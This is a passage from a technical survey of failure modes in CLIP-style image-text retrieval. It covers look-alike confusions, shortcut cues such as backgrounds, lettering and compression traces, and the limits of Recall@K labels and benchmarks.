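Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* that embedding models also confuse similar objects. They drew 13,244 pictures, each with three coloured shapes on a white background, and searched them with captions such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". CLIP ranked the right picture first for 3.5 percent of captions. That is far better than chance in such a large gallery, but low for pictures with plain backgrounds and no hidden shapes.

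To see what went wrong, they counted which shapes appeared in the results in place of the one in the query, with the colour unchanged. Most errors were confusions between a few similar shapes, most often pentagons and hexagons, followed by pairs such as stars and triangles or squares and hexagons. A ski is therefore more likely to be mistaken for a bat than a bench is. Prakash and colleagues also point out that the query "bat" could refer to an animal or a superhero. In our longer query, "a boy swinging" should rule these out if the text encoder uses it.

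Look-alikes in photographs are harder to study, because someone has to decide what counts as the real thing. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 pictures of real animals, vehicles and houses and about 700 pictures of things that resemble them, such as toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns. For each picture, CLIP had to choose between a text about the real object and a text about a look-alike. With the best pair of texts, it was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for always choosing the look-alike.

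In another test, people judged the top five results of searches on Conceptual 12M, a collection of web pictures. The table shows the percentage of those results that were real examples of the object, before and after the query was corrected.

| Query | CLIP | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a real {object}" | 66.3 | 83.3 |
| "A photo of a {object}" | 54.0 | 86.0 |
| The object's name alone | 23.1 | 77.7 |

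The first row is better evidence of misreading than the lowest figure. Its queries were for a real object, and about a third of the results didn't show one. The lowest figure is weaker evidence because a person who types "alligator" may be happy with a drawing of one.

The correction uses a direction in CLIP's embedding space. For each kind of object *k*, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the real pictures from the average embedding of the look-alikes:

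$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{real},k}$$

To search for a real alligator, they averaged these differences over the 15 other kinds of object and subtracted a multiple of that average from the query's embedding. This worked even though the average included no alligators. CLIP's image embeddings must therefore contain a fairly general difference between real things and imitations, which an ordinary query doesn't use well. Koishigarina and colleagues found something similar for colours.

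This correction probably won't separate skis from bats. A toy alligator is an imitation of an alligator, but skis and bats are both real pieces of sports equipment that happen to be long and thin.

### Misreading an object or ignoring a word

A caption that adds an object not in the picture can score well for two reasons. The model may mistake something in the picture for that object, or the extra words may have little effect on the score. A test by Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, helps distinguish the two, although they did not design it for that purpose.

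The test, OHD-Caps, has 1,500 pictures, each with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. Twenty-one of the altered captions add one to three objects that the picture doesn't contain. The added objects are either random, common in the dataset, or often found alongside the things in the picture. The other six captions leave out objects or, if the original caption names none, change some other detail. Guessing would find the correct caption 3.6 percent of the time. CLIP's ViT-L/14 found it 19.0 percent of the time, and the best SigLIP model 39.6 percent. Further training with captions of this kind as wrong answers raised a smaller CLIP model's score from 14.3 to 82.5 percent.

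CLIP fails on a picture if even one altered caption scores higher than the original, and an altered caption that leaves something out may still be true. The 19.0 percent therefore does not mean that CLIP hallucinates objects in 81 percent of pictures.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, changed only the way of scoring. Their F-CLIPScore compares the picture with the whole sentence *s* and then with each of its *N* nouns $n_i$ separately, and averages the results:

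$$F(x,s) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(x,n_i)}{N+1}$$

With no further training, this raised the accuracy of a large CLIP model from 22.6 to 62.2 percent on the COCO pictures in OHD-Caps, and from 12.4 to 46.6 percent on NoCaps, which includes objects that COCO lacks.

Suppose a caption adds a car to a street that has none. The picture probably matches the word "car" poorly, and this low value now brings down the average. If CLIP had mistaken something in the street for a car, the separate comparison would have given a high value and made the error worse. The large gain therefore suggests that many of CLIP's failures on OHD-Caps were not misreadings. The picture embedding held enough information to reject the added object, but the score for the full sentence hardly reflected it. Oh and Hwang likewise conclude that the vision encoder may not be the main cause of object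 hallucination.

F-CLIPScore does not offer this protection when the model actually mistakes skis for a bat. The separate comparison with "bat" would score high for both B and C, and including that score in the average would give the misreading more weight.

Extra training can make a model more likely to accept a caption that replaces an object. For one picture in OHD-Caps, the original CLIP chose a caption with a woman, two children and a tennis racquet, but also with a car and a chair that weren't there. After training on OHD-Caps, it avoided the additions but chose "A lady and two dogs in the park playing with a frisbee". Oh and Hwang observed the same tendency to accept replacements in other examples. Mistaking a ski for a bat is more like replacing an object than adding one, so a high score on OHD-Caps could hide this kind of error.

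### Models that put their reading into words

Newer embedding models can write about a picture before embedding it, which makes some misreadings visible again. In *Reasoning Guided Embeddings*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a short explanation of the query, then embed both together. This raised the average score on MMEB, a collection of 36 datasets, from 65.2 percent for the same base model without explanations to 70.1 percent.

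In one failure, the picture showed a Walker hound, but the model wrote that the dog's three-coloured coat and floppy ears were typical of a beagle, and the search returned "beagle". The explanation shows where the match went wrong. In another example, the explanation correctly identified a man near a tennis net as a professional athlete, but the search ranked "coach" first. A correct explanation does not prove that the match was based on it because, as Liu and colleagues note, the embedding also depends on the original picture and question.

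Explanations can also add errors. When the model explained the candidate captions as well as the query pictures, its Recall@1 for finding the right COCO caption fell from 75.1 to 69.9 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model invented details because a short caption contains little to explain. Explaining candidate pictures as well as the query text instead raised Recall@1 from 53.8 to 56.3 percent, perhaps because a picture contains much more to describe.

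Models that answer questions about pictures still have trouble with look-alikes. For *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 258 photographs from COCO and paired an object in each with a look-alike that wasn't in the photograph, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They asked ten models four kinds of question. For the questions about position, the model had to recognise that the look-alike was absent.

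| Question | Average accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Is the real object in the picture? | 97.36 |
| Is the absent look-alike in the picture? | 77.78 |
| Where is some other absent object? | 72.76 |
| Where is the absent look-alike? | 43.51 |

The models gave a false answer to the second question more than a fifth of the time, and each false answer is a plain misreading. The researchers selected the most confusable pair they could find for each picture, so this isn't the models' error rate for everyday objects. The ten models came from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and Llama families, so the results don't cover the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

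Accuracy fell much further on the fourth question, which is worded as if the object were present. For the five models that could answer with or without written reasoning, average accuracy on this question was 60.93 percent without reasoning and 40.16 percent with it. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors were on pictures where the same model had correctly rejected the look-alike when asked directly. In one case, the model wrote that there was no license plate in the picture, then used a nearby sign as a substitute and gave a position.

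An operator might use one of these models to write labels for an index or to check search results, although the models do not rank pictures by similarity scores. The wording of the question then strongly affects the answer. For picture C, the model is more likely to mistake the ski for a bat if asked "Which hand is holding the bat?", which assumes there is one, than if asked "Is there a bat?"

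## Background, image quality and other cues that stand in for the object

A model can give a picture a high score for "bat" without mistaking anything in it for a bat. If most of the bats in its training pictures were on baseball fields, the field alone may raise the score. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training or test data but isn't what the task is about.

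### How training can stop at an easy cue

CLIP's training loss for picture *i* depends on $p_i$, the right caption's share among all the captions in the batch. This is the fraction in the formula for $\ell_i$ given earlier. How strongly training pushes the right caption's similarity upwards follows from the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1-p_i}{\tau}$$

As $p_i$ approaches 1, the push approaches zero, whichever feature brought the share that high.

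In a batch of four pairs with a temperature of 0.05, a model that has learned nothing scores all four captions as equally similar to the picture, and the loss is log 4, or 1.386. If learning to recognise the bat put the right caption 0.1 ahead of the others, the loss would fall by 1.045, to 0.341. But if the model already recognises the park, no other picture in the batch shows one, and this puts the right caption 0.5 ahead, the loss is only 0.00014. Learning the bat as well would then lower the loss by 0.00012, almost 9,000 times less than in the first case.

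If the batch contained other pictures of parks, the model would need something besides the park to tell them apart. How much a model learns about bats therefore depends partly on which pictures it has to distinguish.

### Digits on pictures and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested what happens when training data contain a perfect shortcut. They gave every picture in Flickr30k and MSCOCO its own number, laid it over the top of the picture as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each of the picture's captions. For example, "A player up to bat in a baseball game" was followed by 1 0 1 9 9 2. Models could still learn from the original pictures and words.

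They trained CLIP further and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both are dual encoders. When the test pictures and captions also had digits, both models got a perfect score. The table shows how often each model ranked the right picture first for a caption (Recall@1, in percent) when the test data had no digits.

| Model and data | Trained without digits | Trained with digits | With digits and LTD | With digits and IFM |
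|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 72.4 | 44.9 | 50.7 | 58.9 |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 46.3 | 7.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 39.5 | 0.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 |
| VSE++, MSCOCO | 30.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the digits, and the extra training had made CLIP worse. Both models would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that contained the same digits.

To check whether the digits did harm simply by covering part of the picture, Bleeker and colleagues put digits on only the pictures or only the captions, where they can't help match the two. CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped slightly at most. Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many different numbers were in use. Using a single number for all the pairs made no difference to CLIP. The more numbers there were, the fewer pairs in a batch shared one, and the worse both models did without digits.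 We would expect this from the loss, since a model still needs some other feature to separate two pictures with the same number.

The last two columns show two remedies. Latent target decoding (LTD) adds a second training goal, which is to predict from a caption's embedding how another language model, Sentence-BERT, represents that caption. An embedding that held only the digits would not be enough for this. Implicit feature modification (IFM) changes the similarities during training to weaken the features the model is currently using. LTD helped both models, but IFM helped CLIP and not VSE++. (The IFM results come from separate runs, in which the figures for the first two columns differed by up to 1.5 points.) The best result recovered about half of the lost points.

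These digits identify a picture more reliably than most real cues do. The experiment therefore shows how much content a model can ignore under a contrastive loss, and the effect will usually be milder with real training data. The digits were also the same for all five captions of a picture, so the results don't show how well a model learns a detail that only one caption mentions, such as the colour of a car.

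### Backgrounds

A background can become a shortcut even if captions never mention it. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on bias in CLIP, uses the example caption "a photo of a landbird". If most pictures with such captions show land, the model may associate the land with the text, which is misleading when a landbird is photographed over water.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how strongly backgrounds register in embeddings. They pasted random objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures. For each one, they compared its embedding $\mathbf{v}_{ab}$ with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone, $\mathbf{v}_a$, and the background alone, $\mathbf{v}_b$:

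$$S = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{ab}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_a+\mathbf{v}_b)}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_a+\mathbf{v}_b\rVert}$$

The average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without captions. Some of this similarity may arise only because such models place all natural pictures in a narrow part of the embedding space, where any two embeddings are fairly alike. Still, the result fits the earlier approximation of a score as a sum of separate contributions.

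The same paper gives CLIP's results on Waterbirds, a test of telling waterbirds from landbirds in which both kinds appear against both land and water. Without training for the task, CLIP was right 74.5 percent of the time on average but only 51.3 percent of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Meivar and Avidan (2026) made the most direct recent measurement for search in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They used about 3,200 objects in COCO photographs as queries to search for similar objects among about 845,000 others, and counted a result as correct if it was the same kind of object. They encoded each query picture twice, once unchanged and once with everything outside the object replaced by grey. Both times they built the embedding only from the part of the encoder's output that lay over the object, so any difference had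 to come from the surroundings.

Recall@1 fell from 81.2 to 40.7 percent for one SigLIP 2 model. The ten models in the test kept between 28 and 67 percent of their original Recall@1. On average, they kept 20 percent for the smallest third of the objects and 80 percent for the largest third. If text search works similarly, a model would rely most on the surroundings for objects like the small, blurred bat in picture B.

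Grey surroundings are unnatural, and they caused part of the loss. The searches that went wrong tended to return objects on plain backgrounds, and a third of the changed results were kites. Meivar and Avidan therefore also pasted objects from another dataset into random real scenes. Recall@1 again fell for all ten models, and for eight it fell by at least as much as with grey.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to put 33 kinds of object into 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy at naming the object was on average 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for some kinds of object and more than 50 points for others. The editing may have changed more than the background, so these figures are probably best read as upper limits on the background's effect.

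They also checked which region each wrong answer was based on. The background accounted for 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 15.6 percent on the edited pictures. That share rose to 33.9 percent when they made the objects smaller. On ImageNet, and on the edited pictures before that change, confusion between similar things, such as a chimpanzee and another ape, caused more errors than the background did.

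These percentages count only errors, so they don't measure how many correct answers relied on the background, which is what matters for studying lucky matches. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a kind of bird, from the water around it.

### Writing in the picture

Lettering can have the same effect, as the logo on the garbage trucks did. *SCAM* (2025) provides photographs for measuring this under everyday conditions. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects together with a handwritten word that names something else. Each photograph has a counterpart of the same scene without the word, so a difference in a model's answers can be attributed to the writing. Another version adds the word digitally, so researchers can check whether artificial lettering is a fair substitute for handwriting.

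Sometimes the writing in a picture is part of what the searcher wants, such as the brand name on a packet when someone is looking for a particular brand of tea. *STARE* (2026) describes a search system for everyday objects that reads the text in each picture in advance, then compares it with the names in the query to reorder the results. For our query, however, matching a sign with the word "bat" on it would be a shortcut.

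### Compression and cameras

Some cues are almost invisible. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined whether embeddings record how a photograph was taken or processed, and whether this affects which pictures count as similar. They studied 47 image encoders: 24 trained on pictures with text, as CLIP was, 11 on labelled pictures, and 12 on pictures alone.

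One test used JPEG compression, which makes picture files smaller by discarding fine detail. The researchers saved pictures with six compression settings and trained a simple classifier to recognise the setting from the embedding. The classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time with the best CLIP-type encoders, compared with about 17 percent for guessing.

They then looked at each picture's nearest neighbours. In one example, from one of the most strongly affected encoders, four of the ten nearest pictures showed the right kind of object when every picture had the same compression. With the same objects in the photographs, that number rose to eight when only the pictures of the right kind shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only the pictures of the wrong kind did.

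Accuracy with randomly assigned compression settings was usually only slightly lower than with uniform compression, so mixing file qualities does little harm in itself. It becomes a problem when quality correlates with content, for example in a gallery that combines heavily compressed sports pictures from one archive with high-quality nature pictures from another.

Image embeddings also carry information about the type of camera used. Among photographs from Flickr, on average 70.1 percent of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP model came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not) as the picture itself, compared with 54.0 percent in DINOv2. People may photograph different things with smartphones than with other cameras, so Ramos and colleagues also collected 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene from the same angle, one taken with a recent smartphone and the other with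 an older digital camera.

The task was to find a photograph's partner, another picture of the same scene. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures in the gallery came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. Recall@1 could drop from nearly 100 percent to below 85. Since the query and its partner share a scene, subject matter can't explain this result.

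CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive to traces of image processing and cameras, and encoders trained on pictures alone were usually the least. This is probably because training on pictures alone often involves random changes to colour and sharpness, which make such traces less useful. The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* compares a CLIP-type model trained with random colour changes and blurring to one trained without them. The changes greatly reduced the traces of compression and their effect on recognising objects, but reduced the traces of cameras less consistently. SigLIP encodes relatively little about compression even without such training, so other factors must also matter.

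All these experiments compare pictures with pictures. A written query has no compression setting or camera, so in text-to-image search these traces could raise a score only if the model had learned to associate them with certain words. This could happen if, for instance, most of the baseball pictures in the training data came from one website, but the experiments did not test it.

### Context as evidence

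Using the surroundings is sometimes reasonable. A baseball field makes a bat more likely, and a person looking at a blurred object in a boy's hands would take the field into account. Meivar and Avidan point out that their test measures how much a model depends on context, and that some of this context is useful evidence. For the SigLIP 2 model, removing the surroundings spoiled about 30 times as many searches as it corrected.

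A calculation shows how much context can help. Suppose that a detector reports a bat in 80 percent of pictures that contain one and in 10 percent of pictures that don't. A report then multiplies the odds of a bat by 8:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bat}\mid\text{report})}{\Pr(\text{no bat}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{bat})}{\Pr(\text{no bat})}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}$$

If only 5 percent of the pictures in a gallery contain a bat, a detection raises the odds that a picture contains one from 1/19 to 8/19, so 30 percent of the pictures the detector returns are correct. If 90 percent of field pictures contain a bat, the same detector's precision on them (the share of returned pictures that are correct) is 98.6 percent. Ignoring the field would lose most of that precision.

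But the value of this evidence depends on the gallery. Suppose a system detects only fields and returns every field picture for the query "a baseball bat". Its precision is 90 percent in a gallery of match photographs where 90 percent of field pictures contain a bat, but 30 percent in a groundskeeping company's gallery where 30 percent do. The system is the same in both cases, and its scores for the pictures may be just as high in the second gallery.

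A system that combines the field with the bat detector also loses precision in the second gallery, but only from 98.6 to 77.4 percent, assuming that the bat detector's error rates stay the same. The field detector is fragile because it uses no other evidence. It would also miss every bat in a garage or a shop.

The field detector's correct results are lucky matches because removing the bat from those images would not change their scores. This is true even in the first gallery, where nine out of ten of its results are correct.

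### When the basis matters to a searcher

Someone who needs one photograph for a poster can look at the results and choose. If picture B shows a boy swinging a bat in a park, they can use it whether its score came from the bat, the skis or the quality of the file.

The basis of a match matters more when nobody checks the pictures. If the groundskeeping company used the field detector to count its pictures of bats, it would report 1,000 for every 300 it had. The basis also matters when someone tests a system on one gallery and uses it on another, because the test result carries over only to the extent that the cue still accompanies the object. People who search for exceptions, such as a bat in a kitchen, need a system that can recognise a bat without its usual surroundings. If a model responds to lettering, sellers or advertisers who supply the pictures can easily raise a picture's ranking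 by adding words to it, without changing the object it shows.

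## What Recall@K and its labels can and cannot show

A benchmark built from captions labels each query with only the picture the annotator was looking at when writing it. Recall@K is the share of queries whose labelled picture appears among the first *K* results. It counts other suitable pictures as wrong, and it counts the labelled picture as right regardless of why the model ranked it highly. Researchers have spent years adding missing labels, but even with a complete set, Recall@K would score a lucky match the same as a grounded one.

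### Suitable pictures that count as misses

In MSCOCO, each picture has five captions, and each caption counts as a match for that picture alone. Many of the captions are general. "A man on a court swinging a tennis racket" fits many of the tennis photographs in the collection, but a search with that caption scores a miss if it returns only photographs other than the one the caption was written for.

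The simplest check is to show people the supposed errors. Hu, Misra and van der Maaten (2019) did this in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* with SCAN, a leading search system at the time. Annotators looked at all 376 of its supposed errors on a set of COCO captions and judged that the caption properly described the picture in 211 of them (56.1 percent).

A later check found an even larger share. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP-type model on detailed machine-written captions, but it improved less on COCO than they expected. They showed each of 500 randomly chosen misses to one to three raters. In 70.2 percent of cases, a majority accepted the picture as a match for the caption.

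The model's Recall@1 was 56.3 percent, so it missed on 43.7 of every 100 queries. If the sample was representative, about 31 of those misses were acceptable, so roughly 87 of every 100 top results suited the query. Stone and colleagues also noticed that some captions were wrong and fitted no picture in the collection.

Both systems are now old, and the two percentages come from different tests. Still, the share plausibly grows as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes while the same labels are missing. Gemini Embedding 2's 37 misses per 100 captions on COCO probably include many good pictures.

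### Adding the missing labels

COCO's usual test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, which makes 125 million pairs. Nobody can check them all, so any correction to the labels depends on which pairs researchers choose to check.

In *Crisscrossed Captions* (CxC), Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) first had people rate the similarity of two pictures or two captions at a time. If two pictures were alike, the caption of one was a promising match for the other. Five raters then scored each promising caption-picture pair from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as a match. The new labels raised the Recall@K of several models by only 1 to 3 percent.

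*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used search models to select the candidates instead. The researchers took 1,333 captions and 1,261 pictures as queries and collected each model's top five results for each query, using five models including CLIP. Online workers rated 43,200 of the resulting pairs "100% YES", "Partially YES", "Mostly NO" or "100% NO". Each batch of 20 pairs included one known match and one random mismatch to catch careless work. The researchers counted both kinds of yes as a match, which gave 21,995 matches, and then added those from CxC. After they removed some unusable captions, 1,332 caption queries had 11,279 matching pictures between them, 8.47 times as many as in COCO.

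The workers' judgments also made it possible to grade the older labels. For caption queries, precision is the share of labelled pictures that the workers accepted, and recall is the share of accepted pictures that have a label.

| Labels | Precision, percent | Recall, percent |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 96.4 | 13.8 |
| CxC | 93.2 | 16.1 |

A COCO label that marks a picture as suitable is nearly always right, but about six out of seven suitable pictures have no label.

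To see whether this affects comparisons between models, Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by several measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Recall@1 put the models in the same order with CxC's labels as with COCO's, with a τ of 1.00. When they used the ECCV labels instead, agreement with the COCO ranking fell to 0.65, and when they also replaced Recall@1 with another measure, mAP@R, it fell to 0.39.

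For a query with *R* suitable pictures, this measure looks at the first *R* results:

$$\mathrm{AP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,\mathrm{rel}(i)$$

Here rel(*i*) is 1 if the picture in place *i* is suitable and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*i*) is the share of suitable pictures among the first *i*. mAP@R is the average of AP@R over all queries. If eight pictures suit a query, a system that gets only the first place wrong has a Recall@1 of 0 but an AP@R of 66.0 percent. A system that gets only the first place right has a Recall@1 of 100 percent but an AP@R of 12.5 percent. In a survey by Chun and colleagues, people preferred the ranking with only the first place wrong.

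The new labels have their own bias, because a suitable picture could get a label only if a model had ranked it highly or CxC had included it. Chun and colleagues measured this bias by rebuilding the labels from one model's proposals at a time. The table shows text-to-image Recall@1 (in percent, with half credit for a partial match) for CLIP and an older model, PVSE.

| Labels built from the results of | PVSE | CLIP |
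|---|---|---|
| PVSE only | 76.5 | 51.7 |
| CLIP only | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| All five models | 76.6 | 64.3 |

Whichever of the two models supplied the candidates scores higher. Using five models reduces this bias but could still miss a suitable picture that all five ranked low.

Machine labelling has become a common alternative. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an automatically labelled benchmark for queries with "not" or "without" contains many false negatives. The paper therefore uses a multimodal language model to judge the results of each search, which works for a gallery of any size. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová et al. (2026) put an assessor's label on every wrong candidate they mined from COCO, and tested two multimodal models as assessors by comparing them with annotators.

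### Generic queries and missed details

A study from October 2026 helps to distinguish real misses from faulty labels. Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, used COCO's spare captions to improve the search itself. One of a picture's five captions serves as a query, and the other four help to describe the picture. If $\mathbf{c}_x$ is the average direction of those four captions' embeddings, and all vectors have length 1, the new score is

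$$s(x,t) = \mathbf{z}_x\cdot\mathbf{z}_t + \beta\,\mathbf{c}_x\cdot\mathbf{z}_t$$

The first term is the usual similarity between picture and query. The second, called caption consensus, compares the query with what other people wrote about the same picture, and β sets its weight.

They tested a version with a third term, which only shifts the balance between these two, on a SigLIP model over 12,500 queries. The labelled picture moved into first place for 1,069 queries and out of it for 392, a net gain of 677 that raised Recall@1 from 54.6 to 60.0 percent.

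Vo and colleagues looked at random examples of both kinds. Where the captions helped, the model usually found a picture with the right general content but missed a detail. It returned a sandwich with meat for a query about a vegetable sandwich, and a desk with one monitor for a query about two. These were real errors that fit the pattern of partial overlap.

Where the captions lowered the score, the query was generic, such as "a double decker bus driving down a street". The new top result was another double-decker bus, which matched the query at least as well as the picture it replaced. Many of these 392 losses are therefore probably errors in the labels, though Vo and colleagues did not have people check them all.

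The improvement doesn't depend on the missing labels. For six models on COCO, adding caption consensus raised Recall@1 by 4.9 to 12.0 points with the original labels, 5.0 to 12.0 with CxC's, and 3.1 to 11.5 with ECCV's.

### Why complete labels would still reward luck

In the toy ranking with the misread skis, B came first, which is a miss if A is the only labelled picture. Suppose someone corrects the labels so that B counts as well. The new label is right, but it turns an unfair miss into a lucky hit, because B still came first as a result of the model mistaking the skis for a bat.

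A misreading could even help a picture get its label. If one of the five models behind ECCV Caption had ranked B highly because of the skis, B would have gone to the workers, who would have found the bat and correctly accepted the picture. Every later model that made the same mistake with B would then get credit for a correct match.

The estimate of 87 acceptable results per 100 has the same limit. It is much more informative about result quality than a Recall@1 of 56.3 percent, but it does not show how many of the 87 depended on the right content.

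Generous labels can also hide incomplete matches. In the first round of ECCV Caption, workers who gave one of the two middle answers had to say what was wrong. In 30.4 percent of the reasons they gave, the caption mentioned something that was not in the picture. Picture D, which has the boy and the park but no bat, might well have received a "Partially YES" and counted as a match.

### A search system without its relations

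Comparing a system with a version that lacks some of its information tests what the score depends on. Conser, Hahn and colleagues (2019) applied this method in *Revisiting Visual Grounding* to Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs (IRSG), a 2015 system. A scene graph lists the objects in a description, their attributes and the relations between them. In "a standing woman wearing dark sunglasses", the objects are the woman and the sunglasses, their attributes are "standing" and "dark", and the relation is "wearing".

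IRSG first proposes boxes that may contain objects. One neural network estimates how probable each kind of object is in each box, and another does the same for attributes. For every relation in the query, a statistical model then examines pairs of boxes and estimates from their positions how probable the relation is. The system looks for the assignment of objects to boxes that makes the following product as large as possible:

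$$\prod_{o} p(o \mid b_o)\;\prod_{a} p(a \mid b_a)\;\prod_{r} p(r \mid b_r, b'_r)$$

The three parts cover the objects *o*, the attributes *a* and the relations *r*, and each *b* is the corresponding box. IRSG ranks pictures by their best assignment. In principle, this helps prevent some of the errors described earlier, because a boy standing beside a bat should score lower than a boy swinging one.

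Conser and colleagues built a baseline that kept IRSG's boxes and its object network but dropped everything else. For each of the *n* objects in the query, it takes the highest probability found in any box, and the score is the geometric mean of these values:

$$S_{\text{objects}} = \Big(\prod_{o=1}^{n} \max_{b}\, p(o \mid b)\Big)^{1/n}$$

If the best box for "boy" has a probability of 0.9 and the best box for "bat" has 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, whether the boy is swinging the bat or has his back to it.

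They ran both systems on 150 short queries and 1,000 test pictures. Each query had several suitable pictures, so they ranked each one separately against all the unsuitable pictures and checked whether it reached the top *k*. The two systems' recall, averaged over the queries, was nearly identical for every *k* from 1 to 1,000. The original IRSG paper had reported a small advantage over an object-only version, but that test used 119 queries and a slightly different measure.

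The explanation might be that the relation models contribute almost nothing, or that the test can be solved without relations. Conser and colleagues found evidence for both.

For the relation models, they took the best assignment in every picture and compared the product with and without the relation probabilities. The two products lay close to a straight line, whereas if relations had made a difference, pictures with the same objects and attributes would have had quite different products. For "clear glasses on woman", the line accounted for 97 percent of the variation ($r^2 = 0.97$), and for over 90 percent of the queries $r^2$ was at least 0.8. Including the relation probabilities therefore multiplied every picture's product by about the same number, which leaves the ranking as it was. Some pictures with very small products could still have changed order despite a high $r^2$, but the matching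 recall curves suggest that this had little effect.

For the test itself, they inspected the queries and a sample of the pictures by hand and found two biases. Some suitable pictures contained only one of each object. If a picture contains one standing man and one shirt, a system doesn't have to work out who is wearing the shirt. Other pictures contained several objects of the same kind, but any of them matched the query. For "black tire on road", a picture may show many tyres, all black and on the road. At least half of the queries seemed to be affected.

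Conser and colleagues then wrote seven cleaner queries, such as "person on horse" and "pillow on couch", with 13 to 96 suitable pictures each, and corrected the labels of the objects named in the queries. The curves of the two systems were again very similar. This strengthens the case against the relation models, but seven queries are few, and some may still be easy without relations. For example, most pictures that contain a person and a beard presumably show the beard on the person.

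A related task, where a system has to mark the two objects in phrases such as "a horse following a person", had the same weakness. An ordinary object detector with no information about relations marked both objects correctly in 56 percent of cases.

### What a deprived baseline can establish

The same comparison works for other kinds of information. An evaluator removes the information the system is said to use, keeps everything else the same, and runs both versions on the same queries. If the version without it scores just as well, the benchmark score is no evidence that the full system uses that information. The rest has to stay the same because a baseline with a better object detector could have matched IRSG even if IRSG's relation models worked well.

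Vo and colleagues used such baselines to explain their own gains. One test was SugarCrepe, in which a model must choose the correct caption for a picture over a wrong one that differs in a detail. The figures are averages over six models.

| What the choice was based on | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| The picture | 81.4 |
| The picture and other captions written for it | 86.6 |
| The other captions only | 85.3 |
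| Captions written for a random other picture | 63.1 |
| A language model's estimate of which caption is likelier text | 44.4 |

Vo and colleagues attribute the gain shown in the first two rows to matching text with text, rather than to better matching of details in the picture, because the captions alone did nearly as well as the captions with the picture. The captions are still useful evidence, since the people who wrote them had seen the picture, but their benefit depends on how closely they resemble the queries. When the extra text came from a different annotation project, Recall@1 rose by at most one point.

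A language model reached 97 to 98 percent accuracy on the word-order part of the ARO benchmark without any pictures, so a higher score on that part is no evidence that a model makes better use of pictures.

Comparing totals does not identify the lucky matches. Suppose a full system and its deprived version each have 60 hits on 100 queries. They may have found the same 60 pictures, or they may share only 20 hits and each have 40 that the other missed. In the second case, removing the information changed the outcome of 80 queries, although the totals are equal. An evaluator should therefore report the changes in both directions, as Vo and colleagues did with their counts of 1,069 and 392.

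Even query by query, comparing the full system with the version that lacks the relation gives only indirect evidence. If only the full system finds a picture, the information about the relation probably helped. If both find it, the relation wasn't needed, but the full system may still have used it while the other version relied on the objects.

### Closer alternatives and finer captions

Hu and colleagues built BISON, a more demanding benchmark in which the wrong picture resembles the right one. They paired COCO pictures that had similar captions, and annotators chose a caption that described one picture but not the other. Two more annotators had to confirm each choice. People judged both pictures in each of the resulting 54,253 examples, so an unlabelled good picture can't distort the score. SCAN chose the correct picture 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

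A correct choice can still be lucky, since the model may pick the right picture because of its lighting or some other difference the caption doesn't mention.

More detailed captions also leave fewer pictures that fit. In *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four dual encoders on COCO and Flickr30k, using the original captions and versions to which other researchers had added details. They report that the more detailed captions raised text-to-image Recall@1 by an average of 16.23 percent relative to the original score, but averaging the individual results they list gives about 12.6 percent. The effect varied a good deal. CLIP's Recall@1 rose from 19.30 to 24.92 percent on Flickr30k but stayed at 16.15 percent on COCO.

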